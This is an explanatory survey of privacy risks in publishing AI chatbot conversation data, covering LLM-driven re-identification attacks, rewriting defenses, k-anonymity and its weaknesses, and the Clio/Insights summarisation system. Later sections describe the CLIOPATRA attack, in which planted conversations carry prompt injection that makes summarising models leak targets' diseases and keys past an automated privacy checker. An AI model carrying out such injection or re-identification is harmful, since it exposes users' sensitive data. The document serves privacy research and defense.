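|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 1,200 | 89% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,200 | 81% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,200 | 45% |
| 1% | 100 | 1,200 | 8% |

The attack works equally well in every row and always produces 1,200 wrong names. Precision falls only because there are fewer people to find. So a precision of 90% in a test where everyone has a profile is a poor guide to the precision in a release where few people do.

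An attacker can improve precision, the share of matches that are correct, by accepting only the most confident matches. In Wen and Li's test, this raised the precision of the six strongest set-ups from 18–45% to 89–97%, though everyone in the test had a public profile. Lermen and colleagues estimate from their Reddit data that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, an attack could find 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision.

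The data are too limited to support that estimate. It holds only if the attack wrongly names at most about one in a million people who have no match, and the test included only 5,000 such people. Even if the attack named none of them, its true error rate could be as high as one in 1,700, which would put precision below 2%. The test shows that strict thresholds help, but not how well they work when matches are that rare.

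Even an attack with low precision can harm the people it wrongly names. Suppose a model matches the nurse's transcript to a dialysis nurse in the next town. The second nurse's employer might then believe that she takes lithium and has received a written warning, and she may never learn why. In Wen and Li's test, when the search results included the right person but the model failed to choose them, it named someone else 82% of the time. The names it gave with high confidence were right 90% of the time for professors but only 48% of the time for actors.

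### Rewriting the transcripts

Redaction leaves most clues in place, so a developer could instead have a model rewrite each transcript in vaguer terms. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested this on the hardest cases. They tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and kept the 53 for which they could verify a match to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. They rewrote those 53 with several methods, then used three models to try to identify the interviewees from the rewritten transcripts.

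The paper's method, AURA, first uses a model with web search to list the details in a transcript that could identify its speaker. A second model rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. AURA compares the result with the original to find the risky passages, drafts several replacements for those passages alone, and keeps the version that reveals least. If two versions are equally safe, it keeps the one that preserves more of the content.

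Li and colleagues listed 340 facts about the speakers' backgrounds and 732 about how they used AI. To measure what each method lost, they had another model check which of these facts a reader could still recover.

| Method | Identified, out of 53, across the three attackers | Background facts kept | Facts about AI use kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 98% | 98% |
| One rewrite, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 98% | 97% |
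| One rewrite, with brief instructions | 11–18 | 89% | 98% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight fixed traits | 10–12 | 67% | 96% |
| AURA, with its best-preserving model | 2–7 | 75% | 98% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4–10 | 77% | 75% |

The strongest attacker identified 40 people after Presidio had removed names and similar details, but only seven after AURA had rewritten the transcripts. Those seven are 0.6% of all 1,250 participants and 13% of these hard cases. The 13% figure is imprecise because there were so few transcripts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 25%.

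The detailed instructions did worse than the brief ones, probably because they told the model to leave as much of the text intact as possible. What was hidden also mattered. The method in the fourth row looked for the same eight traits in every transcript, including age, location and occupation. When AURA used only this list, the attackers identified 3 to 14 people, depending on the models involved. When it also looked for clues particular to each transcript, they identified 0 to 7.

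The last two rows cover differential privacy applied word by word. At the strictest setting, nobody could identify the speakers, but the text no longer contained any of the facts on the list.

AURA kept nearly all the information about how people used AI but lost a quarter of the facts about who they were, especially details of their occupations. This loss might matter more to a researcher comparing nurses with doctors than to one studying how people delegate work to AI. Rewriting can also introduce errors. When people compared 122 rewritten passages from the various methods with the originals, they judged 87% free of false information.

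Wen and Li took 143 of their invented interviews that at least one model had identified and replaced some of the true details with plausible false ones. The average identification rate across 12 set-ups fell from 75% to 34%, compared with 62% after Presidio. Several models' answers mentioned the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors and still gave the right name. Transcripts altered this way would also mislead any researcher who took the details at face value.

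In the same test, telling the attacking model not to identify anyone cut the average to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model then withheld a name, the correct name had already appeared in its search results. An attacker who runs a downloaded model can leave the instruction out.

The attackers in these rewriting tests were strangers with access to the web. Rewriting would protect the nurse less from her manager, because he could recognise her from the written warning, and a rewrite could remove that only by also removing the reason she asked for help.

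## What does k-anonymity guarantee?

k-anonymity hides each person among others whose records look the same. A reader who knows the nurse's job and age should find several records that fit her, with no way to tell which is hers.

An attack on medical records helped inspire k-anonymity. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the records of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives, without names. In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) describes buying the Cambridge voter list for 20 dollars and matching it to the medical data by postcode, date of birth and gender. Six voters shared the state governor's birth date, three of those six were men, and of those three only the governor lived in his postcode. Sweeney had earlier estimated that these three details probably single out 87% of Americans.

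### The definition and a worked example

Under Sweeney's definition, a released table satisfies k-anonymity if and only if each row's combination of quasi-identifier values appears in at least k rows of the table.

The publisher chooses k. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) calls five a common choice and cites US government guidance that statisticians treat three as the absolute minimum. The example below uses three to keep the table small. The table contains ten invented conversations from eight accounts. Country, occupation and age are the quasi-identifiers, and the topic is the sensitive detail. The developer publishes only the last two columns.

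| Account | Details in the log | Details in the release | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the nurse) | Ireland, dialysis nurse, 52 | Ireland, health care, 50–59 | Side effects of lithium |
| B | Ireland, midwife, 57 | Ireland, health care, 50–59 | Divorce |
| C | Ireland, pharmacist, 50 | Ireland, health care, 50–59 | Care of an elderly parent |
| D | France, maths teacher, 31 | France or Belgium, education, 30–39 | Alcohol dependence |
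| E | Belgium, school librarian, 38 | France or Belgium, education, 30–39 | Alcohol dependence |
| F | France, lecturer, 35 | France or Belgium, education, 30–39 | Alcohol dependence |
| G | Spain, tax lawyer, 44 | Spain, tax lawyer, 44 | Depression |
| G | Spain, tax lawyer, 44 | Spain, tax lawyer, 44 | Gambling debts |
| G | Spain, tax lawyer, 44 | Spain, tax lawyer, 44 | Unfair dismissal |
| H | Malta, beekeeper, 71 | Row deleted | Row deleted |

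The developer has generalised some values, replacing them with broader ones, so the nurse, the midwife and the pharmacist all become health workers in their fifties. It has suppressed the beekeeper's row because nobody else in the table resembles him. The lawyer's details already appeared three times, so they needed no change. Every combination of details in the release now appears three times, which makes the table 3-anonymous.

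A stranger who knows only the nurse's country, occupation and age, for example from the hospital's staff page, cannot narrow her down to fewer than three records. Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) write in *t-Closeness* that such a reader cannot pick out her record with confidence above 1/k, which here is one in three. Someone who knows less, such as only her country, will find at least as many matches.

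According to Sweeney, this guarantee holds only if each row describes a different person and the publisher has listed every column that an outsider could match to another dataset. She also warned that other kinds of inference might still reveal who is in the data.

### Counting people rather than conversations

The lawyer's group breaks the condition that each row describes a different person, because all three of its rows come from account G. A colleague who knows that he is a 44-year-old tax lawyer in Spain who uses the chatbot may not realise this, but will be right whichever of the three topics they guess.

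The lawyer got no protection because he writes so often. Software that counts conversations will count a heavy user as several people and leave that user's details unchanged. A developer can avoid this by counting the accounts in each group instead. The lawyer's group would then have a size of one, and the developer would have to generalise the lawyer's rows further or delete them. A person with three accounts could still fill a group alone.

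### Groups that share a secret

The release exposes the school librarian, the teacher and the lecturer because their three rows all concern alcohol dependence. A head teacher who knows that the maths teacher is 31, works in France and uses the chatbot cannot tell which row is the maths teacher's, but can still infer that it concerns alcohol dependence.

Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, call this a homogeneity attack and estimate how often it would succeed by chance. Their example has 60,000 records in groups of five, with three possible sensitive values unrelated to the quasi-identifiers. If the values are equally common, the probability that all five members of a group share one is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups, containing 740 people, would therefore reveal every member's sensitive value.

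With 20 equally common topics, the probability would fall to 1 in 160,000. But people's questions to a chatbot are closely connected to their work and age. Nurses ask about drugs and teachers ask about lesson plans, so real groups will share a topic far more often than this calculation implies.

Side information can expose someone even when the topics in their group differ. The nurse's group contains questions about divorce, an elderly parent and lithium. Her manager knows that she has never married and that her parents died years ago, so he can rule out the first two. He learns about her medication from the remaining topic, lithium, without seeing any text from her conversation.

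### Combining two releases

Suppose the developer later publishes another 3-anonymous table, this time about dialysis staff in several countries. The nurse appears in both.

| Release | Group that fits the nurse | Topics in the group |
|---|---|---|
| All users | Ireland, health care, 50–59 | Lithium, divorce, elderly parent |
| Dialysis staff | Ireland or UK, dialysis nurse, 45–54 | Lithium, visa rules, tax return |

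Each table alone leaves three possible topics for her. Lithium is the only one in both, so a reader who knows her quasi-identifiers and knows that both tables include the same conversation of hers learns that she asked about lithium. This is an intersection attack, and it requires no other personal knowledge of her.

If there are 50 equally common topics and the nurse is the only person in both groups, the chance that her topic is the only one the groups share is about 73% when each group has five members. With 20 members in each group, the chance is well below 1%.

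In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) tested the attack on two census datasets. They drew two samples from each, with 5,000 people in common, made the samples k-anonymous separately and treated occupation as the secret. They assumed the attacker could tell which group each person belonged to. At k = 5, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the people in both samples in the first dataset and 60% in the second. It narrowed the choice to four occupations or fewer for more than 60% and about 95%, respectively. The second dataset had 247 occupations, compared with 14 in the first, so its groups were less likely to share an occupation by coincidence.

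Sweeney had foreseen the problem for a single publisher. She showed that, given two 2-anonymous tables of the same patients, a reader could single out two of them by matching the tables on medical complaint. She proposed building each new release from the previous one, or treating every column already published as a quasi-identifier. A developer that tracks its own releases could do this, but it would not help if the nurse used two companies' chatbots, because neither company would know what the other planned to publish. Ganta and colleagues contrast k-anonymity with differential privacy, whose protection weakens by a known amount with each release.

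### ℓ-diversity and t-closeness

To prevent homogeneity attacks, Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity, which requires each group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive detail. The simplest version counts the different values. A stricter one uses entropy, which measures how evenly the values are spread. If p is the share of the group with a given value, the rule is

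−Σ p log p ≥ log ℓ

where the sum runs over all the values in the group. A group with ℓ equally common values meets this requirement exactly.

The alcohol group has only one topic, so it fails ℓ-diversity for any ℓ above 1. The developer could merge it with the health workers into a group of six with the label "Ireland, France or Belgium; health care or education; 30–59". Half of these records concern alcohol, and the other three topics make up a sixth each. The entropy is log 3.46, so the group satisfies entropy 3-diversity. The head teacher would still see a 50% chance that the maths teacher had asked about alcohol. The merge would also prevent researchers from comparing health workers with teachers.

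A publisher can use ℓ-diversity without knowing which facts an attacker has. To be certain of someone's value, the attacker must rule out the other ℓ − 1 values, so the attacker needs more side information when ℓ is larger. When ℓ = 3, two facts are enough, which is how many the nurse's manager had.

Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian pointed out that values with different names can also have similar meanings. A group whose members ask about lithium, valproate and quetiapine has three topics, but doctors prescribe all three drugs for bipolar disorder. ℓ-diversity also ignores how common a value is outside the group. In one of Li et al.'s examples, 1% of people in a dataset have tested positive for a virus. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results satisfies 2-diversity, yet it raises the apparent chance that a member is positive from 1% to 50%. A group with 49 positive results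 and one negative has the same diversity as a group with one positive and 49 negative, though each member of the first group appears 98% likely to be positive.

Their alternative, t-closeness, requires the distribution of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table. The distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where a change between similar values, such as two drugs for the same illness, takes less work than a change between unrelated ones. If all values count as equally different, the distance is the share of records that would have to change. If 10% of all users asked about lithium but 40% of one group did, that distance is at least 0.3, so the group fails if t is 0.2.

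Because t limits the absolute difference, it allows large relative increases for rare topics. With t = 0.1, a topic that 1% of all users raised could make up 11% of a group, so members of that group would appear eleven times as likely as the average user to have raised it. The rule also weakens the connection between quasi-identifiers and topics, which is often what a researcher wants to measure. Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian accept this loss because a connection that is too clear would let a reader infer individuals' secrets.

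Neither ℓ-diversity nor t-closeness reliably stops an intersection attack. Ganta and colleagues found that both still exposed many people, even though they required much larger groups. In the census dataset with 247 occupations, the average group at k = 10 had 45 members. Adding ℓ-diversity (ℓ = 5) raised the average to about 450, and adding t-closeness (t = 0.4) instead raised it to nearly 1,300.

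### Who decides what an attacker knows?

All these methods start from the publisher's list of quasi-identifiers. Sweeney assumed that publishers could draw up this list accurately, and acknowledged that a mistake would leave people easier to identify. The assumption is reasonable for a table with a postcode, a birth date and a diagnosis, but much less so for detailed records of what people do.

In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers. It had removed the names but not made the data k-anonymous. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008), Narayanan and Shmatikov measured how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their program scored every record by how well it matched the known ratings and dates, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It accepted the best match only if it scored well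 above the second best.

| What the attacker knows | Subscribers singled out |
|---|---|
| 8 ratings, 2 of them possibly wrong, with dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 ratings, with dates to within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, 2 possibly wrong, no dates | 84% |

Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the data with public ratings by a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, to show that they could also put names to records. Two of these users each matched one Netflix record far better than any other. The sample was too small to show how many subscribers could be named this way, and the researchers could not confirm the two matches.

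A single rating rarely identifies anyone, because hundreds of people have usually given the same film the same score. But Narayanan and Shmatikov concluded that any detail an attacker knows about a person becomes an identifier. A colleague might know two films mentioned over lunch, and a sister would know others. Netflix therefore could not have protected its users by marking a few columns as identifying and leaving the rest alone.

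A publisher could avoid guessing by treating every column as a quasi-identifier. Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, calculated what happens as the number of columns grows. Suppose the publisher generalises each column so far that it shows only whether a person is in the upper or lower half, such as older or younger than the median. With d columns there are 2ᵈ possible combinations. If the columns are independent, N people fill them at an average of λ = N/2ᵈ people per combination. The chance that a combination with at least one person in it has at least two is then approximately

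1 − λ / (e^λ − 1)

The table applies this formula to a release of 40,000 people and to the two populations Aggarwal considered, which were roughly those of the United States and the world at the time.

| Columns | 40,000 people | 300 million people | 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 15 | 49% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 2% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
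| 25 | Under 0.1% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | Under 0.1% | 13% | 98% |
| 35 | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 8% |

With twenty yes-or-no details, nearly everyone in the smaller release would have a unique combination, even though each detail alone applies to half the people. A larger release would need only a few more details to reach the same point, because each added detail doubles the number of possible combinations.

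Real details are correlated, which makes people less distinctive than the formula suggests. Someone who works nights on a dialysis unit is probably a nurse, so also stating their job reveals little more. In Aggarwal's simulations, clusters of similar records slowed the loss of anonymity, but almost every record was unique once the data had more than 45 columns. Aggarwal also considered merging each record with its nearest neighbour instead of dividing each column's values into two ranges. As the number of columns grows, the nearest neighbour becomes almost as far away as the most distant record, so merging the two removes nearly all the detail that distinguished them from other records. Aggarwal accepted that generalisation works when there are only a few quasi-identifiers.

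Cohen asked whether a table would be safe even if its publisher treated every column as a quasi-identifier and accepted the loss of detail. In such a table, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness add nothing to k-anonymity, because no column is left to treat as sensitive. An attack that works against k-anonymity there also works against the other two.

Cohen's downcoding attack uses generalised values to infer something about the values they replaced. It works against software that generalises no more than necessary. Suppose such software produces a 2-anonymous table in which two otherwise identical records list the country as "France or Belgium". One person must be in France and the other in Belgium, because the software would have named the country if both had been in the same one.

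Cohen proved that for certain kinds of data, every program of this type is vulnerable. One proof uses fairly natural data whose records form clusters. An attacker who knows the general pattern can almost always narrow down at least three eighths of the columns for a fixed fraction of the records. With more contrived data, the attacker can recover every value with a probability as close to 1 as desired. These results rule out a guarantee that holds for all data, but they don't show how often real tables are vulnerable. Cohen did not test actual anonymisation software, and knew of none that is guaranteed to generalise as little as possible.

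Cohen's other attack used real records from edX, an online platform for courses from Harvard and MIT. The universities had published data on 476,532 students after experts made it 5-anonymous to comply with US student privacy law. The experts checked 17 sets of columns separately. One set listed the courses each student had taken. Each of the other 16 covered a single course and combined enrolment in it with the student's gender, birth year, country and number of forum posts.

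When Cohen combined these sets, 7.1% of the students were unique and 15.3% were in groups smaller than five. Some of this uniqueness was misleading, because many students had not given their gender or birth year and might have matched others if they had. Allowing for these gaps, 1.9% of students, or 9,125 people, were still unique. The list of courses was supposed to be 5-anonymous, but 245 students were unique on that list alone, probably because the experts shrank some groups by deleting rows after checking the group sizes.

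Many students list their course certificates on the networking site LinkedIn. Cohen paid $119.95 for a month of its recruitment tools and searched for 135 students whose certificates made them easy to distinguish. He found matching profiles for three and was roughly 90–95% confident in these matches. Anyone who found the same matches could learn from the release that each of the three had enrolled in a course and failed to complete it.

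An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake by checking that country, age and each topic form large enough groups, then publishing a pseudonym that links all of a user's topics. The set of topics would then work like the list of courses. With only 16 topics, there are 65,536 possible sets, more than one for each person in a release covering 40,000 people.

### k-anonymity and full transcripts

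In free text, almost any phrase can serve as a quasi-identifier for somebody. The nurse's manager, colleagues and pharmacist would each recognise different details. A developer can't know in advance what each of them knows, so the only safe list of quasi-identifiers would include every phrase in the transcript.

A 3-anonymous set of full transcripts would then have to contain at least two others that match hers phrase by phrase. Nobody else has pasted in her manager's email, so the developer would have to generalise all three texts until they were the same. Each transcript might be reduced to a label such as "A health worker asks for help with a dispute and has a question about medication". Only requests that many people make in the same words, such as a short one for a pasta recipe, would stay unchanged.

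A developer could instead generalise a few chosen details in the text, such as age, job and town. The transcripts would then be k-anonymous only for those details. In the redaction tests by Krčo and colleagues, far more people remained identifiable with an incomplete list of details to hide than with a full one.

### Tables of coarse labels

k-anonymity is most useful for a table with a few broad columns, one row per person and large groups. Suppose a developer publishes the main topic of each of a million users, along with 100 countries, ten types of occupation and five age bands. There are 5,000 combinations of the last three, so the average combination contains 200 people. Users are not spread evenly, and the developer would have to merge or delete the small groups, but most people's labels could stay as they are.

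Such a table would stop a stranger from matching the nurse's row to the hospital's staff page. It would also let a researcher compare how often health workers and teachers ask about medication, using true values rather than randomly altered ones. If the table has one row per person, anyone can check the group sizes by counting rows.

The developer could also treat the topic as a quasi-identifier. The table would then amount to a list of counts, each covering at least k people, and a lone question about lithium would never appear in it. Developers that set a minimum group size for summaries of conversations rely on much the same idea. Counts can still reveal what a person asked about if everyone in their group asked about the same topic.

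Deleting small groups also changes what a researcher can learn. The edX release left out 121,160 of the 597,692 registrants (20%), disproportionately the most active and unusual students. In an AI log, the same rule would barely change a count of common requests, but it could delete most of the evidence of a rare form of misuse.

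## Does a minimum group size make summaries of conversations safe?

A minimum group size protects people fairly well from readers who have only the published summaries, but much less from someone who can add their own conversations before the developer analyses the data. Most of the evidence on both points concerns Anthropic Insights, the best-documented system of this kind.

### How Insights summarises conversations

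*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's original design and includes the instructions for each model. The table shows how the nurse's conversation moves through that design. The wording in the last column is invented.

| Step | What the system does | What becomes of the nurse's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | A small model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, in at most two sentences and without names or places | "The user asked for help replying to a written warning and whether a medication could cause a tremor" |
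| Group | Software turns each answer into 768 numbers and groups the answers whose numbers are closest | It joins other requests for help with disciplinary letters |
| Drop small groups | The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts | It stays if enough other people asked for similar help |
| Describe | A larger model reads 50 summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description | "Help employees respond to disciplinary action" |
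| Check | A model rates the description from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (nothing identifying), and the system removes those that score too low | The description scores 5 and appears in the results with a count |

The current version works in much the same way, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Researchers write the questions, and the system tallies the answers to multiple-choice ones. It also merges some groups that are too small instead of dropping them. The system puts each conversation in only one group per question, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. The nurse's question about lithium comes after a longer discussion of her work problem, so it might not appear in the results.

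Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy of the original version on 5,000 conversations. A model gave about 10% of the raw conversations a score of 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. After the first step, this share fell to about 1.5%. Almost all the final cluster summaries scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

These ratings came from the same kind of automatic checker that the system uses in its last step. Tamkin and colleagues had tried the checker on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly. But its instructions cover only whether a text contains identifying details. One example in them gives the top score to a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts, because nothing in it points to a particular person. The ratings therefore show that the summaries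 rarely identify anyone by themselves, but not what the nurse's manager could learn by combining a summary with what he already knows.

Anthropic applies all the protections only when it uses the system for research. When its safety staff look for misuse, they switch off the minimum group size and the final check, and they can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few employees may see those results.

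### How this differs from k-anonymity

*Urania*, a 2025 paper on a similar system from Google, describes Insights' protection as "loosely based on the notion of *k*-anonymity". Both methods hide a person in a group of a minimum size. Insights counts accounts as well as conversations, so the Spanish tax lawyer's three conversations could not form a group by themselves.

Unlike a k-anonymous table, a cluster summary can contain quasi-identifiers that fit only one person in the group, because the conversations are similar but not identical. Suppose 60 people ask for help with disciplinary letters, and the model describes them as "health workers, including dialysis staff, who received warnings after disputes over holiday rotas". The group meets a minimum size of 50, but the details about dialysis and holiday rotas may come from one nurse's conversation.

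The nurse's privacy then depends on whether the describing model leaves out such details and whether the checker detects them. The describing model is instructed to leave out private information, but also to be specific and to distinguish the group from similar ones, and an unusual detail is a good way to do that.

Tamkin and colleagues did not claim k-anonymity for the system. They considered both k-anonymity and differential privacy difficult to apply to free-text descriptions, so they relied on several imperfect protections and measured the result. This works best if the protections fail independently. If each of three steps missed 5% of private details at random, only about one in 8,000 would get through all three. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the failures may be correlated. In their version, the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote and checked the descriptions. If it leaves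 an age and an illness in a description, it will probably also let them through when it checks.

### OpenAI's fixed labels

OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) avoided free-text descriptions by having models sort messages into categories that the researchers had written in advance. The study covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The researchers also analysed employment data in a secure environment, which gave results only for groups of 100 or more users, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

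OpenAI has since published the instructions for these models. One model assigns each message one of 24 topic labels, which OpenAI then combines into seven broad topics. The nurse's request for help with the warning would probably count as "personal writing or communication", and her question about lithium as a health question. Another model labels each message as related to work or not, and its instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a work-related message.

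A fixed label cannot repeat anything from the nurse's conversation, because it existed before she started typing. A minimum of 100 users therefore protects a count of labels much as k-anonymity protects a table. But with fixed labels, researchers can count only the activities they thought of in advance, while Tamkin and colleagues designed their system to find uses and risks nobody had predicted.

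OpenAI has added further protection since that study. Its OpenAI Signals project, which began publishing regular statistics on ChatGPT use in February 2026, combines minimum group sizes with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published shares. It also merges rare work activities into an "other" category.

### Recovering a suppressed count

Leaving a small category out of a table does not always hide how many people are in it. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a group contains 100 conversations, and Claude has rated each user's frustration as low, medium or high. The system reports 70% as low and 29% as medium, and leaves out "high" because it falls below the minimum. A reader who knows the three categories can subtract:

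100 − 70 − 29 = 1

One user was therefore highly frustrated. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm, because the reader can't tell who the user was, but it would if the recovered number helped someone learn a sensitive fact about an identifiable person. That position is reasonable for frustration. However, the same subtraction on a question about jobs could reveal that exactly one dialysis nurse had asked for help with a disciplinary letter, and the manager who wrote the letter might guess who she was.

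Rounding gives some protection in larger groups. If the group had 1,000 conversations and the system rounded to whole percentages, the missing category could contain between 0 and about 20 conversations. In a group of 100, each percentage point is one conversation, so rounding removes no information. The developer could instead merge the small category with its neighbour and report 30% as "medium or high".

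Subtraction can also reveal information about one person when both published figures meet the minimum. Suppose a developer with a minimum of 100 users reports that 12 of the 101 users at a hospital asked about psychiatric medication and, in another table, that 11 of the 100 users there who work days did so. The remaining user works nights and must be the twelfth who asked. Anyone who knows that the nurse is the only night worker who uses the chatbot can combine the tables to learn that the nurse asked about psychiatric medication.

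The smallest area in OpenAI's published tables is a US state, so its groups are far too broad for this example to apply. Anthropic draws a new random sample from a different period for each study, which makes it hard to subtract one study's counts from another's. Anthropic says it would reconsider the risk if it ran several studies on one sample or followed the same users over time.

### The audit by Imperial College London

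In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies with Insights, and it published the resulting cluster summaries in August. Before publication, Anthropic staff read every summary, and the company asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with the offer of more.

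Anthropic gave the lab a threat model, a description of who might attack the data, what they could know and what would count as success. The published version updates the one the lab used. It describes a competent outsider who knows how Insights works and has the most capable AI models available. This attacker can use anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain, including news archives, social media and public chat collections such as WildChat.

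The attacker succeeds by linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about that person, or linking an organisation to something it has not made public. Learning a fact about a small, recognisable group also counts, so the attacker doesn't have to single out one person. Anthropic considers narrowing a summary to twenty real people much worse when the summary is about ending a relationship than when it is about swimming.

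The lab identified no users and found no violation of the threat model. It connected one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description contained phrases peculiar to that project. Anthropic decided that this exposed nobody, since many unrelated people use the software. It also thinks a company's private tool is very unlikely to appear in a cluster, because the studies left out business customers and a cluster would form only if many unrelated people used the tool.

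Anthropic nevertheless promised to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to change how Claude writes descriptions so that they repeat less of the distinctive wording. It also promised to try the lab's linking method on future releases before publishing them.

The audit is good evidence that a stranger could not easily identify people from these summaries. It is weaker evidence about attackers with private knowledge. The nurse's manager knows about the quarrel and the warning through work rather than a public source, so he falls outside the threat model. The lab also received finished summaries, so it could not test whether someone could have influenced them by adding conversations before they were made.

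### Planting conversations around a target

The protection from a minimum group size relies on the other members of a group being real people unconnected to the attacker. If the minimum is k, an attacker can plant k − 1 conversations that resemble the one they expect their target to have had. The system will then publish a summary only if the target's conversation joins them, because the group is otherwise too small. If a summary is published, the target is the only real person in the group, so any fact in it that the attacker did not plant must have come from the target.

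Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested this attack in *CLIOPATRA*, a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2026. Their planted conversations also contained instructions intended to make the system's models repeat the target's details, a technique called prompt injection.

The researchers attacked a copy of the system that they had built on their own computers, not Anthropic's live service. They invented 100 medical conversations as targets, added each in turn to 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, and set the minimum group size to 50. The attacker knew the invented user's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out which of 47 diseases the user had mentioned.

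Annamalai and colleagues ran the copy with four families of models. The two middle columns of the table show how often two attackers named the right disease when they had to answer every time. One searched the summaries for keywords, and the other used a language model to read them. The last column covers an attacker who answered only after finding a summary that matched the target.

| Models in the copied system | Right disease, keyword search | Right disease, language model | Cautious attacker: answers given for 100 targets, and share correct |
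|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65 answers, 98% correct |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19 answers, 100% correct |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20 answers, 100% correct |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17 answers, 100% correct |

A model without any summaries guessed the right disease for 22% of the targets from their age, gender and symptom. The middle columns include such guesses whenever the keyword search found nothing. With Claude, 17 of the 34 correct answers came from the summaries and the other 17 were guesses. The last column is therefore a better measure of what leaked. Its highest figure, 65, is for Qwen, which Anthropic does not use.

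The Claude version of the copy used Claude Haiku 3 to summarise conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to describe groups. Both are old models by late 2026, and newer ones may resist planted instructions better. The summarising step is weak even without an attack, since Haiku 3 left the disease in 49% of its summaries and the user's age in 22%. Mentioning the disease isn't clearly an error, because the model's instructions are to remove names and places but still say what the conversation was about.

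Annamalai and colleagues also tested the system on secrets that it should clearly remove. They wrote 100 requests for help with building an app, each containing a company's name and a password-like access key. With the Claude models, their attack recovered the key from 56 of the requests. The requests asked the assistant to keep the key exactly as written, which may have made the key more likely to remain after the first step.

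#### Larger samples

The attack worked on far fewer targets when the system analysed more conversations. Annamalai and colleagues measured this with an attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one. With the Claude models, the cautious attacker extracted the disease of 26 out of 100 targets from a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8 from a sample of 10,000, and 2 from a sample of 100,000. A larger sample contains more real conversations that the target's can be grouped with, so the system is less likely to group it with the planted ones.

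The 2% rate is imprecise because it is based on only two people, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 7%. The studies in Anthropic's pilot each used about 250,000 conversations. If the rate kept falling at the same pace as samples grew, it would be a little over 1% at that size. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a handful of people is a serious breach, because privacy protection should cover everyone in the data, not only the average user.

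#### The automatic checker

The final check failed to catch these leaks. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on the 163 cluster summaries, across all four model families, from which the cautious attacker had extracted a disease. None scored low enough to be removed, even when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the checking. More than half received the top score of 5.

According to the explanations that came with the ratings, the summaries contained no names or places, age and gender are common details, and the illnesses were not specific to anyone. Each point is true, but the attacker already knew the target's age and gender and used them to recognise the right summary. The checker has only the text of the summary, so it cannot tell which details somebody else could match to a person.

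Because a person reading the summaries might notice something odd, Annamalai and colleagues designed a second version of the attack whose summaries looked like ordinary requests. With the Claude models, about 15% of these summaries still mentioned an age, gender or symptom, compared with all of them in the first version. The second version extracted 25 diseases instead of 26. The researchers measured its subtlety by counting such details, not by showing the summaries to human reviewers.

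#### Would a higher minimum help?

Anthropic has promised to raise the minimum, which would make planting harder because the attacker must plant almost as many conversations as the minimum. Unlike the copied system, Insights also sets a minimum number of accounts, so the attacker would need almost that many accounts too.

A high minimum might also make the describing model less likely to read the target's summary, though the experiment could not show this. In the 2024 design, the model reads a random 50 summaries from each group. If the minimum were 500, the attacker would have to plant 499 conversations, and the target's summary would have only a one in ten chance of being among the 50. In the copied system, the model read as many summaries as the minimum, so with exactly 49 planted conversations it always saw the target's.

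An attacker who doesn't know the minimum has a similar problem. Annamalai and colleagues planted 1,000 conversations in a sample of 100,000, and with the Claude models 9% of the targets joined the planted group. The model then read 50 of about 1,000 summaries, so the target's summary would be included about 5% of the time. The attack could therefore expose at most about one target in 200.

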